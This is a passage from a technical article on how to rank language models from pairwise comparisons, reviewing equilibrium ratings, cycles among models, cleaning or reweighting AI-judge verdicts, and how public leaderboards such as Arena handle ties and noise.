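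*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On the original prompts, only a few models ranked differently under the equilibrium method than under Elo, by a place or two. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top model, did badly. With 250 copies added, it fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500.

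With this method, exact copies don't affect the results, but slightly reworded prompts still can. The choice of equilibrium also matters, since one version ranked the leading models separately and another had three of them tied for first. The judge was also the top-ranked model, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

They also simulated developers who keep releasing models to top the leaderboard. Under Elo, the models specialised in whichever skills the first prompts happened to favour, while under the equilibrium ratings they improved across a wider range of skills.

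Lanctot and colleagues argue that repeated tasks should sometimes count, because repetition is a useful way to give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues reply that ignoring copies of models but not of prompts is inadequate when anyone can submit prompts. Who is right depends on why prompts are repeated. Coding prompts should carry more weight if they are common because many people use models for coding, but not if one company submitted them to lift its own model. The votes alone don't distinguish these cases, so a leaderboard should state how it weights prompts.

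The number of judgments required is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues needed eight judgments for each of 136 pairs of models on each of 500 prompts, or 544,000 in all. For the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard, even one judgment per pair on each prompt would take about 45 million.

### Are cycles widest in the middle?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of similarly skilled strategies that beat one another in cycles. Very strong and very weak strategies form few cycles, while those in between form many.

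Czarnecki and colleagues measured the shape by building clusters the way the repeated lottery builds tiers, taking the most even mixture at each step. They generated about 1,000 agents per game, mostly from search programs with different search depths and random seeds. In nine games, including 3×3 Go, Connect Four and StarCraft II, the largest clusters were at middle skill levels.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that some games contain long cycles. In a game with enough moves, strategies can be designed to identify an opponent's strategy from its early moves, then win or lose according to any chosen table of results. In full-sized Go, this gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Few people would ever play these strategies, so we can learn little from the proof about cycles among serious players.

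Not every game has this shape. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among zones, the clusters kept growing towards the top. The pattern in the other games also depends partly on the choice of agents. For example, Czarnecki and colleagues included some that were trying to lose, so that the sample would reach the narrow bottom of the shape.

If language models followed this pattern, a single ranking would be most reliable at the top, where most readers look. The four-way tie on LiveBench is weak evidence against the pattern, because the method deliberately emphasises tasks that separate the best models. A proper test would compare many models on the same prompts, measure the size of each tier, and correct for noise. Leaderboards often have many models of nearly equal strength in the middle, and noise alone produces many cycles among them.

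### Removing or reweighting contradictory judgments

All the methods so far take the judgments as given. Another approach is to repair the judgments first and then fit a single score. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, clean the data used to train an AI judge:

1. For each question, compare every pair of answers in both orders, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.
2. Find the groups of answers in which a chain of preferences or ties leads from each answer to every other and back.
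3. Within each group, rank the answers by their number of wins.
4. Delete the judgments that contradict this ranking.

This removed about a fifth of the training data. A small judge trained on the rest placed 50.5% of answers in contradictory groups, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the data. Deleting a fifth of the data at random brought little or no improvement.

These percentages can be much higher than the share of circular triples in the same data. If seven answers have a perfect ranking except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to one contradictory group, but only 5 of the 35 triples are circular.

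Contradictions fell sharply, but the judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a gain of about four questions out of 650. The repair can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate, because it still relies on that judge's verdicts to rank the answers in each group. If a judge is biased toward long answers, the repaired data will have the same bias.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, discard whole prompts instead of single judgments. They wrote four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench and had an AI judge compare 20 language models' answers to every version. In each category, they kept the 25 of the 50 versions with the fewest cycles of three or four models, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to samples of 20 of these.

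With GPT-5 as the judge, the filter raised the average rank correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.864 to 0.888. It helped in five of the eight categories and hurt in the other three. The comparison also favours the filter, because Arena's ranking comes from a single-score model, which cannot represent cycles. Removing cycles would therefore improve agreement with that ranking even if some of the cycles are real.

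Reweighting the judges keeps all the data. In the model by Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, the probability that judge k prefers i to j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))/σₖ)).

A judge with a smaller σₖ distinguishes good items from bad ones more clearly. When two items' scores differ by 1, a judge with σₖ = 0.5 prefers the better item 88% of the time, and a judge with σₖ = 2 does so only 62% of the time. The model estimates the scores and every σₖ together, without human labels, and gives more influence to judges with a smaller σₖ.

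Qian and colleagues ranked summaries using judgments from eight small language models. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.452 when they averaged the win probabilities, 0.494 when they fitted a Bradley–Terry model that weighted the judges equally, and 0.505 when they gave each judge its own σ. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting a single score per summary.

Judges with fewer cycles got more weight (rank correlation 0.95). However, the reported cycle rate for one quality of chatbot replies averaged 44%. With six replies per conversation, at most 8 of the 20 triples (40%) can be circular, so the count probably also includes contradictions between the two presentation orders.

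The model cannot distinguish a correct judge from one that is consistently wrong. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, the final ranking may favor them too. A judge whose preferences form a real and stable cycle also appears unreliable under this model, since no set of scores fits all its verdicts.

### Public leaderboards

Arena still published one rating per model in November 2026. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) calls this Elo, but Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, so the ratings don't depend on the order of the votes. They do depend on which models were compared and which prompts visitors wrote.

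Arena's votes are a poor source for counting cycles because the text leaderboard has only about 102 votes per pair of models on average, which gives each win rate a standard error of about five percentage points. Its 427 models form 12.9 million triples, and if all the models were equally good, noise alone would make about 3.2 million of these circular. A count of cycles would therefore mean little without an estimate of how many come from noise. Makur and Singh's test of fit on votes from the site cannot replace such a count.

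Marris and colleagues could not apply their three-player method to these votes either, because each prompt has answers from only two models. Arena could collect suitable data by sending a fixed set of prompts to all the leading models and asking several visitors to judge each pair of answers.

Leaderboards also have to decide how to count ties. If a tie counts as half a win, a model with 52 wins and 48 losses gets the same win rate as one with 5 wins, 1 loss and 94 ties. The second model's win rate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points instead of 5, so error bars calculated as if there were no ties would be about four times too wide.

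The Davidson model, which Huang, Sun and Yang use as a check, gives ties their own probability:

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)),

where a and b are the exponentials of the two models' scores, and ν controls how common ties are. If ν is 1, two equally good models tie a third of the time. The Davidson model still gives each model a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle.

### When is one ranking enough?

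One ranking is enough if readers want to know how models do on average against a stated group of opponents and prompts, and if the order stays the same when all pairs are weighted equally and near-copies are removed. The scores should also predict new votes about as well as a more flexible statistical model does.

Huang, Sun and Yang ran a version of this last test with GPT-5 as the judge. The Bradley–Terry scores predicted held-out comparisons slightly better than each pair's past win rate did. Those win rates were a weak baseline because they were noisy, with at most 50 comparisons per pair in each category. A rating plus one cyclic plane would be a stronger baseline.

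A cycle also matters less when it is unlikely to affect the decision. Someone who wants the best model can ignore a cycle among mid-ranked models if one model clearly beats all the others.

If these conditions fail, the leaderboard should show tiers as well as scores. Resampling the votes shows how stable the tiers are. In the example where A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are even, A would be in the top tier in every resample, and B and C in only about half of them. These frequencies are more informative than a single run, which would put B and C either level with A or below it.

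A ranking should be reported with the cyclic share of the table, which is the part that a single score per model leaves unexplained, but only if the share comes with an estimate of what noise would produce. Suppose 20 models fit a single-score model perfectly, each pair has 100 votes, and the typical favourite wins 60% of the time. Noise alone would then produce a cyclic share of about 18%, so a measured share of 20% would not be a concern, but 40% would be. The share should also be calculated separately for the leading models, because large margins elsewhere in the table can hide a cycle among them.

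Rankings by task help when models have different strengths. The most useful addition is probably a simple table of the win rate and number of votes for every pair of models, split by which model's answer appeared first. Readers can then compare the models they are choosing between, and researchers can apply any of these methods to the same data.
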